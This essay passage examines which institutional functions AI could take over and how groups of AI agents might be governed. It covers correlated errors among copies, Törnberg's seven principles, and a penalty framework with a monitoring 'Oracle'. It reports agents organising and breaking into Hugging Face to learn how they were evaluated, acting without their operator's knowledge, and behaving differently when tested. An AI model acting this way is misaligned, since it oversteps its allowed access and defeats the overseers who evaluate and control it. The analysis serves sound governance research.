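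Routing a message also achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Bullock and colleagues cite a government's fraud detection system as an example. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged didn't exist, but the tax department had no clear process for acting on the warnings, so it responded slowly and inconsistently. Giving the system the power to close firms itself would solve this, but somebody would need the authority to grant that power.

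Summaries are partly a convenience. An AI that can read everything could write each of the town's officials a summary for her purpose, and the repair crews would no longer have to plan from a crude priority score. But Hadfield and Weingast's landlords needed a public standard to coordinate a boycott. If each landlord's own AI judged separately whether the contractor had cheated, the AIs might reach different answers, and the boycott would then fail. If all the landlords consulted the same AI, it could do the job of the guild or the court. It would then be their institution, and whoever controlled it would control the standard.

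Memory looks like the easiest institutional function to hand over to AI. Farrell and Shalizi imagine paperwork in a Nebraska field office proving valuable when combined with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. An AI system could make such connections across a whole government, which no archivist could do. But a town also keeps records to hold people to what they said. Residents can't check whether somebody has altered the record by asking the system that keeps it, so they would need a copy kept by someone else.

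### Functions that would probably remain

Getting people to reveal private information is harder to automate. Copies of one AI system with the same aims need no incentive to be honest with each other. If such copies ran both divisions in Radner's example, they could report the true value and cost of the parts. But the town's suppliers would use AI systems with different aims, which would still need an incentive to be honest.

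A powerful system could instead watch people so closely that it hardly needed to ask them anything. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to make monitoring much cheaper, since it could analyse camera footage continuously. But they also expect people to use AI to hide their activities, for instance through complex financial structures or false identities. They call this contest a "legibility arms race". Farrell and Shalizi give a similar example from China. If senior officials relied on AI-written reports about their subordinates, the subordinates could have their staff write documents designed to influence the AI. They also cite Yang's (2026) argument that dictatorships suppress the open dissent from which an AI could learn to predict unrest.

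Even so, a sufficiently capable system might outwit the people it watches in a small town. But it would need access to private homes and accounts, and residents would reasonably want rules about what it could look at.

Copies also perform badly at checking. Suppose each of three inspectors misses a dangerous fault 10 percent of the time. All three miss it 0.1 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they are copies that always make the same mistakes. If half of each inspector's misses come from a blind spot that all three share and the rest are independent, all three miss a fault about 5 percent of the time, and adding a hundred more copies will barely help.

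A better model can make up for this. A single inspector that misses only one fault in a thousand does as well as the three independent ones, so the town could drop the second and third inspections. But the town would still need a way to check that miss rate. The inspector and its copies can't measure it on their own, because they won't count the faults they all miss. Somebody has to test the inspector with faults from another source, or wait for the pipes to fail.

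Evans and colleagues want AI systems with different values to audit each other. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and a court's AI might review risk scores that the executive branch uses. Otherwise, they say, financial regulators will send business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate AI-run trading platforms. This is a strong argument for giving regulators capable AI. But if both sides use the same model, the audit may miss the errors it is meant to find.

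Of institutions' functions, intelligence is least likely to replace authority over aims, if Waldron and Estlund are right that being wise does not give anyone the right to rule. Törnberg makes the related point that experiments can show whether a group of AI agents stays within the objectives people gave it, but not whether those objectives are legitimate. Anyone who thinks a machine could discover moral facts may reject this, but the town would still have trouble recognising the discovery.

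The last function of institutions is to correct the powerful. The friction that Ball wants to remove also protects people from bad orders. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of twenty officials, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is about 12 percent. If copies of one AI system with the same 10 percent chance of refusing replace the officials, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all twenty obey rises to about 90 percent.

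This calculation is too favorable to human officials, since fear can make all twenty obey, as it did many officials in China in 1958. Developers could also build a system that refused illegal orders much more often than people do. The outcome would then depend on whether it refused the right orders and who could change its instructions. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that AI-assisted bureaucracies will be less controllable than critics fear and supporters hope, partly because nobody can see exactly what information the models filter out.

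Casper compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved the technical problem, because reactors reliably produce power and bombs reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to. The danger of nuclear war remains because of who controls the bombs and why they might use them. Casper thinks AI that does what its operators want could leave people in a similar danger. Another commenter answered that safe laboratory equipment is worth inventing even if some laboratories don't use it, and Casper agreed that technical solutions are useful. They mostly disagree about whether the AI safety field gives technical solutions too much attention.

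The comparison may not hold if one group gets far enough ahead. Casper thinks it unlikely that a small coalition will take over the world, since no country managed it with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* is less confident, arguing that a leading AGI project will be more powerful relative to everyone else the faster AI improves, the longer the improvement lasts, and the less the project depends on outsiders. It says present evidence does not rule out progress that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. If that happened, there might be no court or rival strong enough to correct the leader afterwards, so the checks would have to exist beforehand.

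### Seven principles for groups of AI agents

AI agents may form organisations whether or not anyone designs rules for them, and copies that share information easily can also share an aim that nobody gave them. OpenAI's agents formed an organisation in July 2026. According to Törnberg, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and divided up tasks. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about how OpenAI was evaluating them.

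Törnberg draws seven principles for designing AI institutions from earlier research on human ones. His main example is science done by AI agents, which can produce papers much faster than anyone can check them.

| Principle | In a journal for AI researchers | How it could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those who benefit must contribute | Operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them on submitting papers | Superficial reviews, or collusion between reviewers |
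| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Agents become editors on their record, and independent appeals can overturn their decisions | Established evaluators gain too much power |
| Different functions stay separate | Whether a claim is sound is one decision, and how much attention it deserves is another | The separate parts coordinate badly |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and write before seeing each other's reviews | Agents that seem different share the same errors |
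| Criticism leads to correction | Publication is provisional, and replications earn rewards | Pointless or strategic challenges |
| People set the direction | People choose research goals, and agents choose the methods | Agents chase measurable progress and miss unexpected discoveries |
| Rules change with experience | Operators compare different rules in experiments and revise them | Rules that work separately fail in combination |

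The credit system makes the supply of reviews grow with the number of papers. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator who submits 10,000 papers must supply 30,000 adequate reviews. But somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, which adds work and gives a good deal of power to whoever does it.

Some of the principles also conflict. Agents that share information quickly are less likely to judge independently, and a public record that makes agents accountable may help them coordinate in ways nobody authorised. Törnberg recognises this and presents the principles as hypotheses to test. He designed and runs MoltJournal, a non-profit journal for AI research agents that implements five of the principles, but he has not yet reported results from it.

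### Penalties for AI agents

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific system of rules in *Institutional AI*, a companion to the paper on Cournot markets. They worry that an agent may behave well in training and then pursue other goals when it has tools and a reason to use them. Their framework is therefore meant to make good behaviour in the agent's interest, whatever its goals are.

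A public document, the manifest, lists what each agent must or must not do and what happens if it disobeys. A monitoring program, the Oracle, compares the agents' logs and messages with the manifest. A Controller then moves each offender through a diagram of possible standings, called a governance graph. For example, a pricing agent might go from active to warned after a suspicious price, then to fined and then suspended. It could return to active after a period of good behaviour.

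Pierucci and colleagues also prove that the penalties can deter violations. An agent that would gain g by breaking a rule does better by complying if the sanction S is greater than g, because g − S is negative. The proof assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If the monitor catches only half, S has to be more than twice g.

The proof also depends on who counts as a player, because it defines the best outcome as the one with the highest total payoff to the players. In the Cournot example, two competing firms earn $3,200 between them and two colluding firms earn $3,600, so collusion is the best outcome if only the firms are players. Somebody has to decide whether the customers count too, and the proof takes that decision about purposes as given.

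### Capture, overhead and rules made for people

Whoever writes the manifest or runs the Oracle could favour their own agents. Pierucci and colleagues make the rules public and the records open to audit, which would make crude favouritism easier to spot but would help less against rules written to suit their drafters. Lovén thinks such reforms often move the risk of capture without removing it. If a public cooperative shares out computing power, for example, the people who write its allocation rules become the new gatekeepers. He adds that a partial reform can be worse than none. Publishing models for anyone to inspect helps little if only a few firms can afford the computers to run them.

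Every rule also takes work to design and apply. Pierucci and colleagues estimate that a graph with two standings needs about three settings, such as how long a suspension lasts, and one with four needs at least eighteen. The two-standing graph treats a small pricing anomaly like a blatant cartel, while graphs with more standings are harder to adjust and understand. Human oversight takes work too. If agents make 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to approve each one, the town has to hire 42 people to do nothing else. Hall suggests keeping human approval for decisions such as whether to deploy a powerful new model, and relaxing it elsewhere. This seems sensible, but somebody has to notice when a decision that looked routine turns out not to be.

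Rules designed for people may also fail to constrain AI agents. Pierucci and colleagues note that human institutions rely on conscience, emotion and reputation as well as penalties, and that AI systems might lack reliable equivalents of the first three. They therefore rely on penalties alone. But a fine deters a contractor because he wants the money, and it may not deter an agent trained only to finish a task. Suspension is a more serious threat, but the operator can start another copy of the agent under a new name.

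Törnberg's remedy is to hold identifiable people or organisations responsible and to record which model did what. The operator then has the same reasons to control its agents as an employer has to control its staff. This is probably the most practical answer at present, though it weakens if agents learn to act without their operator's knowledge, as they did in July.

A human rule can also become too strict when machines apply it. Tesla's driver-assistance software once had a feature that let cars roll through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. This is illegal, but police officers can usually choose to ignore it. In 2022 Tesla recalled the software after an American safety regulator raised concerns. Bullock and colleagues note that lawmakers write many rules expecting officials to enforce them loosely, so automatic enforcement could be oppressive. They also hope that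 automatic enforcement will expose bad laws and lead to their reform.

The only way to find out which rules work on AI agents is to try them. Törnberg proposes comparing matched groups of agents under different rules. But Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A rule that controls agents in an experiment may therefore fail outside it, and the risk is greatest with the most capable agents.
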